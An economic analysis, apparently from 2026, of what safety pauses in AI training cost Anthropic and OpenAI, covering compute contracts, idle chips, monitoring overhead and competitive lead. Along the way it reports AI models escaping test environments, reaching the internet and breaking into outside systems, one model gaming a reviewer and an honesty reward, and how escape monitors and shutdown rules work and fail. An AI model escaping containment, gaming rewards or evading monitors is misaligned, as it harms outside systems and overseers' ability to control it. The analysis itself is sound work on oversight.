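Anthropic would still need to adapt the work to the chips. Forlini describes software the company built to spread work across chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD, which should help. However, if a short-term deal had weeks left, Anthropic would save nothing on it until it ended.

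Anthropic has also told investors that its customers want more computing than it can supply. During such a shortage, the rental price may understate the value of the lost training, because the developer would have paid more for the chips. But a shortage also means that the idle chips could do other valuable work. In a glut, the developer might be committed to a $2.50 contract for chips that nobody else would rent for more than $1. Its bill would be the same as in a shortage, but the lost use would be worth much less than the bill.

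A minimum-spending contract can also allow some savings. Sean calculates that Google's minimum averages about $16.5 billion a year. If Anthropic planned to spend $17 billion with Google in a year, it could cut $84 million and save the full amount because it would still be above the minimum, but the same cut would save nothing if it planned to spend exactly $16.5 billion. If the minimum applied to the whole seven years rather than to each year, Anthropic could also make up the shortfall by buying more later.

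### How much of a developer's fleet one stop affects

Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that most of this went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If final training runs take a similar share of research computing at Anthropic as at the companies Denain and Wu studied, stopping one would affect only a small part of the computing Anthropic pays for.

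Anthropic's compute bill in the third quarter was about $107 million a day. If about two-thirds of that paid for research, research cost roughly $71 million a day. Final runs would cost between $7 million and $16 million a day at the lowest and highest shares of research spending in Denain and Wu's study, 9.6 and 22.6 percent. Stopping them for two weeks would cost $96 million to $226 million if the chips sat idle, or about $19 million to $45 million if 80 percent of the chips' time went to equally valuable work.

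These estimates are rough because the shares come from other companies and earlier years. The shares are also uncertain for those companies. For example, excluding the Hailuo models lowers MiniMax's share to 12.2 percent, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 6.4 to 23.5 percent.

An annual average can also understate how much of the fleet a run uses while it is running. If OpenAI had done all of its final training for 2024 in 100 days, those runs would have taken about 35 percent of its research computing on those days. At that share, Anthropic's runs would cost about $25 million a day.

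Denain and Wu also count unreleased models as part of a company's other research, so their share for final runs would exclude a huge run that a developer abandoned. The share of computing that goes to large runs, which is the relevant share for a halting condition, is probably higher than their figures suggest.

The cost depends on what the halting condition covers. If it stops one run, other research can use the chips, but if it stops all experiments on models above a certain ability, much of that research has to stop too. In the extreme case, a two-week halt to all of Anthropic's research computing would idle about $1 billion worth of capacity. The main alternative use would be serving customers, who might not need that much extra capacity at short notice. A narrow halting condition therefore costs much less, both per chip and in total, but it may let dangerous work continue elsewhere in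 the company.

### Who bears the loss

A developer that owns its chips bears the depreciation itself. Suppose each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the servers and networking. At the historical depreciation rate of 32% a year, each chip loses about $16,000 of value in the first year, or $1.83 an hour. For 100,000 chips, that comes to $4.4 million a day, compared with $6 million in rent, which also has to cover the building, the electricity and the cloud company's profit. Owning chips therefore doesn't make leaving them idle much cheaper, but an owner can sell them or rent them out without a supplier's permission.

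Anthropic owns very little of its equipment. According to Global Data Center Hub, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 and had signed about $321.4 billion in leases that had not yet begun.

A developer that leases its chips also bears the loss as long as it keeps paying. The owner receives the same rent whether the chips are training a model or switched off. Lenders are affected only if the developer stops paying or the chips are worth less than expected when the lease ends.

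One reported deal shows how several parties can share that risk. In June 2026, Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described plans by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to raise about $36 billion in debt. A company set up for the purpose would buy Google's TPUs and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom would protect the safer portions of the debt against a fall in the chips' value. The holders of the riskiest $4.5 billion would normally lose money first if Anthropic failed to pay, but a two-week pause would cost them nothing.

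Reserved cloud capacity works in much the same way. A provider such as CoreWeave owns the chips and owes money to its lenders, but the customer keeps paying during a stop. The provider loses money if the customer goes bankrupt, or if the contract ends and nobody else wants the chips. The customer's prepayment reduces this risk a little.

Under a $6.3 billion agreement lasting until April 2032, Nvidia must pay for CoreWeave capacity that other customers don't take, according to Sacra's *Nvidia backstop fuels CoreWeave expansion*. The agreement protects CoreWeave and gives its lenders more confidence. It doesn't help a developer that has reserved chips and wants to stop using them, because CoreWeave has already sold that capacity.

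In all of these arrangements, the developer pays for a short safety pause. Suppliers and lenders share the loss only if the stop is so long or damaging that the developer cancels contracts or can't pay, so they have little reason to object to a two-week pause but strong reason to worry about an indefinite one.

### Why the bills matter more in a long stop

Anthropic's customers can leave much more easily than Anthropic can get out of its compute contracts. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage. Many of them can reduce their use or cancel with little or no notice. If a long halt left Anthropic with an outdated model, customers could switch to a rival within weeks, while most of Anthropic's computing bills would stay the same.

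The $69.8 billion due over 12 months is slightly more than Anthropic's annual revenue would be at its third-quarter pace, so the company needs to keep growing to pay for computing and staff. Anthropic told investors that it must expand revenue "rapidly" to meet its commitments.

At the end of September, Anthropic held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments and could borrow another $14.8 billion. That would cover the next year's commitments about twice over, even before counting money from the share sale, so Anthropic could afford to stop a large run for several months.

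A halt would cost more in lost revenue than in idle chips. If a 90-day halt delayed a model that would have increased Anthropic's quarterly revenue of $17 billion by 20 percent, the company would lose $3.4 billion in sales. With 80 percent of the chips doing equally valuable work during the halt, the idle cost for the example cluster would be $108 million, about a thirtieth as much. Some of the lost sales might only arrive later, and serving those customers would have cost money, but neither correction is likely to close the gap.

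A fall in revenue could also delay outside financing. Zinner reports that Google has agreed to provide up to $20 billion more on request through 2030, but the money depends partly on Anthropic's revenue over the previous year, and Google can defer funding if Anthropic misses its targets. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in stages as Anthropic reaches agreed levels of computing capacity. A short pause is unlikely to affect either arrangement, but a long one could reduce Anthropic's access to Google's money when falling sales made it more useful.

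Public shareholders may add to the pressure to keep a run going. Anthropic's offering price of $83 a share valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). A 1 percent fall in the share price would erase about $15 billion of that value, roughly 180 times the cost of leaving the example cluster idle for two weeks. Executives who fear such a fall have a reason to avoid stopping even when the direct cost is small, though investors might not react that way to a safety pause, and some might welcome it.

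Anthropic has warned investors about dangers that might lead it to stop a training run. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes about 94 pages of risk factors, including the possibility that autonomous models will cause large-scale harm. Anthropic also warned that it may become less able to measure whether its models are safe as they get better at hiding their objectives. In the November amendment, it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of AI dramatically speeding up progress. Rijo understands that meeting this definition would trigger extra safety rules.

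These warnings are more about the harm models could do than about the cost of stopping a run to prevent it. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to accept real costs for safety. If so, investors may be less prepared for a long halt than they should be, and the company may find it harder to explain one.

Anthropic has some room to cut data center spending because it secures buildings and power early and puts off larger purchases of chips. Chips and related equipment account for about 80 percent of a data center's cost, by Tully's estimate, so postponing an order could save most of the money for a new site. But Anthropic arranges its computing 12 to 18 months ahead. A developer that begins a long halt today has therefore already committed to most of next year's bills, though it can reduce those for the year after.

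## OpenAI's training pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI paused part of its training for safety reasons twice in the summer and fall of 2026. It announced the first pause on August 18, after two weeks without reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing to release. It had never before paused development over a safety concern, as Forlini reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The second pause followed an incident on September 20 and ended on October 1.

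OpenAI called the pauses costly but gave no dollar figure. If each pause had stopped work on 100,000 chips, the net idle cost would have been between $7 million and $84 million per pause, depending on how long it lasted and how well OpenAI reused the chips. The lost time may have cost more. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August, with no public start date, and in September the company abandoned a run it could have resumed.

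### What stopped in August and what continued

In July, OpenAI models escaped from a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. OpenAI responded by pausing inference on its research clusters for every frontier-model run that could execute code or use tools with internet access. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the jobs on its clusters one at a time to decide which could resume.

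OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it intended to deploy. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates the start of this pause to late July.

On August 7, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. A model at that level can find and exploit serious flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance. As its written safety policy required, OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

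The RL pause began before August 7, so the Astra announcement probably didn't trigger it. OpenAI seems to have decided on that pause at the time, whereas its response to the Astra result followed a rule it had set in advance.

By August 18, some of the work was running again:

| Activity | Status on August 18 |
|---|---|
| RL on the latest models meant for release | Two-week pause over |
| Largest planned frontier RL run | On hold |
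| Astra workloads that didn't meet the new security rules | On hold until OpenAI moved them to safer systems |
| Astra training and testing that met the rules | Continuing |
| Smaller training runs and evaluations | Continuing |
| Other research and work on customer products | Continuing |

OpenAI said that "a significant number" of Astra workloads were still waiting. It moved safety and alignment research to the new systems first. This probably delayed commercial work further, but it let researchers gather the evidence OpenAI wanted before starting larger runs.

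OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research." That includes both the cost of stopping and the engineering work of isolating workloads from one another and from the internet, which OpenAI would have needed to do eventually even if it had never paused a run. Doing this work during a pause may have been cheaper, since engineers didn't have to keep the old systems running for the jobs on hold.

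### The largest planned run

OpenAI held back its largest planned RL run while it used smaller runs to study how its models behaved and whether its safeguards worked. The word "planned" suggests that the run had not begun. If so, OpenAI postponed the run rather than interrupting it, and had no partial RL training to lose.

OpenAI may still have had a finished pretrained model waiting, which would become outdated like any other checkpoint. If OpenAI had not finished pretraining, the hold could have cost it very little, because the RL run couldn't have started yet.

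There is no public confirmation that the run went ahead. In mid-August, Forkast reported that some lower-risk training related to Astra had partly resumed while the largest run remained on hold. OpenAI could have started that run between then and the September stop. If it did not, the earliest it could have done so was October 1, when it resumed training its most advanced models. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives that date but does not mention the run put on hold in August.

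If the run was still on hold on October 1, the hold had lasted at least 44 days, counting from the August announcement. Renting the example cluster of 100,000 chips at $2.50 per chip-hour for that long would cost $264 million. OpenAI is very unlikely to have left so many chips unused for six weeks. If 80 percent of them were doing equally valuable work, the net idle cost would fall to about $53 million.

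Some of that other work also helped the delayed run. Finding a fault in the grading on a small run avoids the expense of finding it on 100,000 chips. OpenAI would probably have done some of these tests anyway, and the time those took wasn't lost to the hold.

### What the new monitoring costs

Before August, OpenAI mainly monitored internal coding agents and frontier RL runs. That month, it extended monitoring to all RL training and evaluations involving tool use by models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. It also began monitoring all other tool use by Astra.

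The system first uses small detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. If they find something suspicious, they pass the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power and check the model's actions and written reasoning for unauthorized access, data theft, destructive behavior and attempts to get around safeguards.

OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. The extra cost for a whole run therefore depends on how much of the run consists of inference:

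extra computing ÷ original computing = 0.20 × share of the run that is monitored inference

If 70 percent of the computing in an RL run goes into inference and OpenAI monitors all of that inference, monitoring would add 14 percent to the computing bill. On the example cluster, that comes to $840,000 a day, or $84 million over 100 days, which equals the cost of leaving the whole cluster idle for two weeks. If OpenAI had no extra chips for monitoring, the 100-day run would take 114 days.

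Monitoring could therefore delay a long run by about as much as the August pause did, and the delay would recur on every run. A rival that skipped monitoring would save that time. The delay might still be worthwhile on economic grounds alone if early warnings prevented longer stops.

A spokesperson said that OpenAI would not pass the cost of the monitoring on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company didn't disclose how much of its computing it monitors, so outsiders can't calculate the total cost. It has acknowledged that reading a model's reasoning doesn't prevent all misbehavior and can lead the model to hide its intentions.

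Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, said in an interview that he wouldn't be surprised if testing raised the computing needed to develop a model tenfold (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *What Would It Take to Restart?*). Nvidia would sell many of the extra chips, so Huang has a financial interest in that forecast. But if he is even partly right, a 20 percent overhead on some workloads is only a small part of the computing that safety will eventually require.

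### The 30-minute rule

The August announcement also set a condition for halting individual runs and tests. When the monitoring system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a top-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Under the rule, staff who still don't understand an alert after half an hour have to stop the run, which puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue. If the rule required proof of danger instead, a confusing alert could leave a run going for hours while staff investigated. OpenAI separately aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern, so a run could continue for about an hour after detection even if everyone followed the rule.

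False alarms would be fairly cheap. Stopping the example cluster for an hour costs $250,000, and a ten-minute restart adds about $42,000. One such stop a week would cost about 0.7 percent of the cluster's rent. An immediate stop during RL could cost more because it discards the model's unfinished attempts. Many alerts would concern a single evaluation on far fewer chips, so the cost could also be much lower.

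Pausing a run for an hour costs little and doesn't leave a manager explaining a missed release date, so the rule is easier to follow than a condition that could stop a company's main run for months. Deciding whether to resume the run is harder if the alert turns out to be real and nobody knows how long the repair will take.

### The September stop

On September 20, an OpenAI research model reached the internet from a training environment that was supposed to keep it offline. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert in no more than 15 minutes, and a human reviewer was looking into it three minutes after that. An automatic shutdown should have followed but failed, and staff stopped the run by hand about two and a half hours after the alert. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) discusses this delay alongside US lawmakers' push for AI "kill switches."

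That was roughly five times as long as staff should have needed under the 30-minute rule. Zinner reports that OpenAI attributed the delay to confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. There is no sign that anyone kept the run going to save money. Even if the model had been using all 100,000 chips in the example cluster, stopping it two and a half hours earlier would have given up only $625,000 of chip time. Even an inexpensive stop can be delayed if the automatic shutdown fails and staff are unsure who should act.

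The monitoring worked better than the shutdown, but when OpenAI reviewed its logs, it found other attempts to reach the internet whose severity the system had underrated. In August the company had said it was working toward fully automatic shutdown for severe problems and clearer rules about who could stop or restart a run, and a month later it was still working on both.

OpenAI then stopped all training, evaluation and inference in which its most capable models used tools. In a post that Kahn quotes, Micah Carroll, who leads OpenAI's preparations for AI that can improve itself, described the pause more broadly, as covering "all inference for our most capable models."

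The difference affects the cost of the stop. A model doesn't use tools during pretraining, so under the narrower description OpenAI could have kept pretraining its next model throughout. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI later resumed RL and "internal use" of its most advanced models. That suggests customers could still use the models OpenAI had already released.

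The starting date is also a little unclear. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that OpenAI decided to halt on September 25. But OpenAI described the work as still paused in a technical report published the same day, which implies an earlier start. The stop therefore lasted between 6 and 11 days.

OpenAI set conditions for restarting instead of a date. It said it would first confirm that it had closed the gap in its network restrictions and then test its defenses further. Teams of AI agents tried to break out of their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. Some of the computing power OpenAI used during the stop therefore produced security work that was useful outside the company.

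Training resumed on October 1, this time without internet access. The public learned of the restart on October 23, more than three weeks later.

During the stop, OpenAI also proposed a stricter routine for future runs in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which recommends requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues. Ideally, this would be a safety case, which is a detailed, evidence-backed argument that a run is safe enough to proceed. Preparing one takes time, so a developer that began only after an incident would leave its chips idle in the meantime. If it kept the document up to date during the run, it would need to revise only the parts that the incident had disproved.

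### The run that OpenAI abandoned

OpenAI decided not to resume training the model that had reached the internet. It planned to start a new run instead, even though it said the training process "already correctly penalized this behavior."

That detail makes the decision more surprising. If the grader had rewarded the model for reaching the internet, engineers could have corrected the grader and continued from an earlier checkpoint. The grader already scored the behavior correctly, so there was no obvious error to fix. More training might have removed the tendency, but OpenAI chose not to rely on that.

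OpenAI didn't disclose the size of the abandoned run or how far it had progressed. The loss also depends on where the fresh run starts. Suppose the abandoned run had used the example cluster for 70 days of pretraining and 15 days of RL. If the fresh run started from the end of pretraining, OpenAI would lose the 15 days of RL, worth $90 million at rental prices. If it repeated the pretraining, OpenAI would lose all 85 days, worth $510 million.

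The lower figure is more plausible because OpenAI published no evidence of a fault in the pretraining. The true cost may be much lower still, since the company called this a research model and might have trained it on a small part of its fleet.

OpenAI gave up this run because of the model's behavior, whereas Meta dropped Behemoth because its results were disappointing. OpenAI's decision is the clearest public case so far of a developer abandoning work for safety. But outsiders don't know the model's commercial value, so they can't tell how much OpenAI sacrificed. An experimental model that OpenAI never meant to sell would be much easier to give up than the successor to Astra.

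### How the two stops compare

The August pause lasted longer, but the September stop may have been more expensive per day because it covered more kinds of work. The dollar figures below are calculated as if each stop affected the example cluster of 100,000 chips. The low figures apply if OpenAI immediately moved 80 percent of the chips to equally valuable work, and the high figures apply if it left them all idle.

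| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two weeks for RL on models meant for release; no public end date for the largest run | 6 to 11 days |
| Idle cost | $17 million to $84 million for the two-week pause | $7 million to $66 million |
| Stranded work | None reported | One abandoned run |
| Lost time | Two weeks of RL, and several weeks for parts of Astra's development | 6 to 11 days, plus any time needed to repeat the abandoned run |

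In August, researchers could use the freed chips for smaller runs and evaluations, which OpenAI wanted before starting the largest run. In September, much of the company's work with its most capable models stopped at once, so the chips had fewer other uses. If OpenAI reused only half of the chips, an 11-day stop would cost $33 million, about twice the cost of the two-week August pause with 80 percent reuse.

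The number of chips may also have differed. If the September stop affected a tenth of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI, the rent would be about $10 million a day instead of $6 million. But pretraining could have kept many of those chips busy, so the size of the larger stop is uncertain.

Rivals probably gained days or weeks on OpenAI, not months. They gained up to two weeks on the models whose RL OpenAI paused in August and up to 11 days in September. The hold on the largest run may have given them more time, but only if OpenAI would otherwise have been ready to start it.

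### How much the pauses hurt OpenAI

On November 30, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost," as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). They didn't quantify it. They were proposing limits that all AI developers would share, partly so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. That gave them a reason to emphasize the disadvantage of pausing alone, although it doesn't mean they exaggerated it.

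The only dollar estimate in Fortune's coverage of the August pause is for the computing OpenAI used to investigate the Hugging Face break-in, on which experts told the magazine it had probably spent between $4 million and $15 million. That would pay for between 16 hours and two and a half days of the example cluster. The estimate doesn't cover the training that OpenAI put off.

Astra's release suggests that the August pause did limited damage. OpenAI had launched the model as GPT-6 Astra by September 11, five weeks after announcing that the model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* acknowledges that parts of the model's development and release were delayed by several weeks. A delay of that length could still have cost OpenAI a lot of revenue.

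The launch is weaker evidence about the pause's full cost, because Astra was already far enough along in early August for OpenAI to test its hacking abilities. The Next Web reported that Altman still expected to ship new models soon and that the pause would affect later releases. The delay to the largest planned run would therefore push back the release of some future model. OpenAI never published its original schedule, so nobody outside the company can measure that delay.

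By the time Astra launched, OpenAI was also short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200-a-month plan, to preserve capacity for existing subscribers using Astra. Its cheaper plans and its service for software developers stayed open.

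A company that turns away paying customers for lack of chips should have plenty of uses for any chips that a pause frees. A chip rented at $2.50 an hour costs about $1,800 a month, so moving it from training to serving customers would recover its whole cost if it could serve at least nine Pro subscribers.

However, the signup freeze shows only that OpenAI had demand for chips, not that it could easily move them from training to serving customers. Research clusters may lack the software or network connections needed to serve customers. New subscribers also expect service to continue after training resumes, so if OpenAI had accepted thousands of Pro customers during a two-week pause, it would have needed other chips for them in the third week. Chips that are free for a short time are better used for research jobs that finish within days or for extra capacity for existing customers at busy hours.

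The freeze also came between the two stops, when the largest planned run may still have been on hold. If so, OpenAI was short of capacity even without that run and had probably already put the run's chips to other use, so the hold would have cost little in idle chips. Some research chips may have sat unused while customers waited, but OpenAI had a strong financial reason to avoid that.

Pausing may also have saved OpenAI some money. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Andrew Freedman, head of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems and other senior safety staff. Experienced researchers are expensive to replace, and the knowledge they take with them can help a rival. Nobody has published figures on how many people stayed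 because of the pause, so this benefit is as hard to price as the lost time.

### Doubts about how long the restraint will last

Freedman considered the August pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, but said its length and strength would depend on "market pressures" and on how hard it is to verify alignment inside the company. Those pressures were already visible when OpenAI announced the pause. Days earlier, Anthropic had said its own safeguards made a similar pause unnecessary, and both companies were preparing to go public. Axios noted that neither was stopping development altogether.

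Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, saw the pause as a positive sign. She argued that developers should take the time they need to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to, rather than wait for a fixed period. An open-ended pause would avoid paying for idle chips after a problem is solved, but its cost is harder to predict because a difficult problem could turn two weeks into an indefinite hold.

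The September incident showed how hard it is to know when a pause has lasted long enough. OpenAI ended its two-week RL pause after strengthening its research systems, but a model got out again about six weeks later. Kahn concluded that the August improvements were insufficient. A longer pause in August might have prevented the September stop and saved the abandoned run, but only if engineers had used the extra time to find the gap that let the model out.

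Zinner questions whether the company that lost control of a model should decide alone when to restart. An outside review could delay the restart and add to the idle cost, but it would also make it harder for the company to cut a pause short for commercial reasons. In October, the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the fixes.

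Any further restraint in the United States will probably have to be voluntary for now. Condon reported that after OpenAI announced the September stop, President Donald Trump told reporters the country would not be "putting on brakes." Earlier that month, Altman had told employees that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary slowdown with other developers, but acknowledged that some might refuse.

The two stops together halted RL on some of OpenAI's most advanced models for 20 to 25 days between late July and October 1, or about a third of the time. A company can absorb that once, especially when it has just launched a successful model. But OpenAI expects to "hit pause" again as AI develops and new problems emerge. If it lost a third of its RL time every quarter while a rival lost none, each new pause would be harder to justify to employees and investors.

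## Anthropic's training delays of autumn 2026 and the value of a lead

Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, also slowed down. On August 31, it disclosed that it had paused part of its reinforcement learning for several weeks. On November 30, it announced that it had delayed the start of pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks. Only the reinforcement learning pause interrupted work already under way.

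Idle chips probably cost Anthropic little in either delay. If the six-week delay affected the example cluster of 100,000 chips and Anthropic put 80 percent of them to equally valuable use, the net idle cost would be about $50 million. The lost time may be worth far more. At the recent pace of progress, the length of tasks the best models can handle grows by about 30 percent in six weeks, although a developer that continues its other research during a delay loses less progress than that. Anthropic's shares rose 16 percent on the day it announced the delay, but too much else happened that day to attribute the rise to the delay.

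### The RL pause in August

On July 30, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models got online because of a configuration mistake in an outside company's test environment. Five days later, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts it was collecting for METR.

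Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the response. The company paused external cybersecurity tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also paused "higher-risk RL environments" for several weeks. An RL environment is a set of tasks with their simulated workspace and grader.

Anthropic used the time to build a classifier, a small model that monitors for escape attempts. In tests, it blocks the attempt, ends the task and alerts a person. Using it in training was harder, because a model that loses reward whenever the classifier catches it may learn to avoid getting caught. Anthropic modified the training version to reduce that incentive. By August 31 most RL was running again, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better classifier.

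Nolan (2026) wrote in *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had paused training of unreleased models, which sounds like a complete stop. Anthropic's own description is narrower, and the difference affects the cost because a developer that pauses some environments can keep training the same model on others. If the paused environments made up 30 percent of the work on the example cluster and nothing replaced them for three weeks, the idle cost would be $38 million. Filling the gap with other tasks would bring that close to zero, though the model would get less practice at the paused tasks.

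The disclosure surprised people because Anthropic had argued in August that it had no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards. On August 21, Heath (2026) asked in *Will Anthropic slow down?* what would make the company do so, and suggested that its alignment work might be ahead of OpenAI's, its internal models might be less capable, or it might have seen warning signs it hadn't discussed.

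Anthropic had probably already paused some RL by mid-August, since the pause followed the July incidents, lasted several weeks and was mostly over by the end of August. This doesn't strictly conflict with its earlier position. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) describes the earlier argument as being about pausing because models were becoming more capable, whereas Anthropic paused these environments because its containment had failed. But outsiders judging in mid-August whether Anthropic was willing to slow down didn't know about the pause, which was important evidence.

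### Three days of discarded training

Anthropic had also lost three days of training in February, during the RL run for Mythos Preview. Staff noticed the model writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It was also adding excessive caveats to collect a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a checkpoint from before the model had learned these habits, changed the environments and resumed training.

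On the example cluster, three days cost $18 million. Anthropic hasn't published the size of the run, so the real figure could be well below that. The loss was small because the company noticed the problem early and still had a checkpoint from before it began. If Anthropic had noticed the problem three weeks later, going back to the same checkpoint would have cost $126 million or more.

In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production RL environments for a month because it had been creating environments faster than its staff could check them. It rebuilt the software behind them and found problems in more than 10 percent of the environments. The freeze took up engineering time instead of chip time. Around the same time, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features.

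One experiment suggests that this effort was worth the money. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulated tests, the model tended to break out of its restricted workspace and attack other systems. The same model before that training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave as badly. A developer that leaves flawed environments running to save a few weeks may therefore end up with a model it has to retrain or abandon.

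### The later start for the next model

Dario Amodei announced the second delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an essay that also proposes legislation for the whole industry. Anthropic had recently decided that its next generation of models required better alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved the start of pretraining from November to January, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the protection of its weights. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted the decision. Anthropic made it voluntarily, nine months after dropping its commitment to pause unilaterally.

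Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January, according to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The company itself judges that progress, so outsiders can't predict the start date from a test result. The length of the delay from "November to January" is also unclear, since it could be six weeks (November 20 to January 1) or thirteen (November 1 to January 31).

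The delay covers only pretraining, so Anthropic can still do RL on models it has already pretrained, run small experiments and serve customers. But it has moved some of its staff. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that dozens of technical employees had left the RL, pretraining and inference teams in recent months to work indefinitely on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. More than 100 others, including several senior leaders, were in the process of moving. If they stay in their new jobs, the loss to capabilities research will outlast the delay.

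Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) treats this pause as the main news in the essay. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some launches slipped as a result. The release pause probably costs more in the short term than the pretraining delay, because it holds back models that Anthropic has already paid to train and could otherwise sell.

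Some readers doubted that the pretraining delay cost Anthropic anything. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and be moving on to RL, as it would have anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a deception. Anthropic announced the delay on the last day of the month in which it had planned to start and hadn't published its original schedule, so outsiders have to trust its account of what it postponed.

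Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is similarly cautious about Amodei's broader claim that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or a large part of its commercial lead, for its mission. He writes that the company sometimes does the right thing when that hurts it, sometimes doesn't, and at other times has little choice.

### Why a late start wastes less than a stop midway

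Anthropic had no half-trained model to lose. It may have prepared data and tested ideas on small models, but most of that work will still be useful in January.

A late start also lets the developer apply what it learns during the delay to the whole run. Suppose researchers spend the six weeks finding a way to train the same model with 10 percent less computing. On a 100-day run that would have cost $600 million, they save $60 million. If the developer had instead stopped the run on day 60, the improvement would save at most $24 million over the remaining 40 days, and changing the method partway through might not work at all.

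Anthropic's reasons for the delay are also reasons to act before the run begins. If it had started pretraining in November and improved its security in January, thieves would have had weeks to steal checkpoints from poorly protected systems. And if better alignment requires different pretraining data, changing the data beforehand is far cheaper than repeating the run.

The chips are also easier to reuse, because a developer that knows it won't need a cluster for six weeks can schedule other jobs on it. That advantage shrinks if the delay might be extended.

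The finished model still arrives at least six weeks later than planned, unless engineers use the time to make the run shorter.

### The 14-day wait

The essay also introduced a smaller delay. When Anthropic finishes training a model that pushes the frontier forward, researchers working on the abilities of later models must wait 14 days before they can use it. Teams working on safety and security don't have to wait (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors, which then do the same.

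No chips need to stand idle during the wait, because researchers can keep using the previous model. The cost is the extra speed the new model would have given them:

research time lost = length of wait × (1 − 1 ÷ speedup from the new model)

If the new model makes research 20 percent faster, a 14-day wait sets research back about 2.3 days. If it doubles the speed, the setback is 7 days. Amodei suggests that a law should require a wait of 60 to 90 days. A 90-day wait would set research back 15 days in the first case and 45 in the second. The setback therefore grows as models get better at research, which is also when the wait is most needed. Constantin points out that Anthropic adopted the wait weeks after saying it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

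Reuters sees the gap between Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's recommendation as a sign of investor pressure to release models quickly. That is plausible, but even a private company would have a competitive reason to choose a short wait, because a voluntary rule doesn't bind its rivals as a law would. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says it may get longer.

### How far ahead the leaders are

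Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He added that they are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If "a few months" means three, a six-week delay uses up nearly half of the largest lead one US company is likely to have over another. It also uses up about an eighth to a quarter of the US lead over China.

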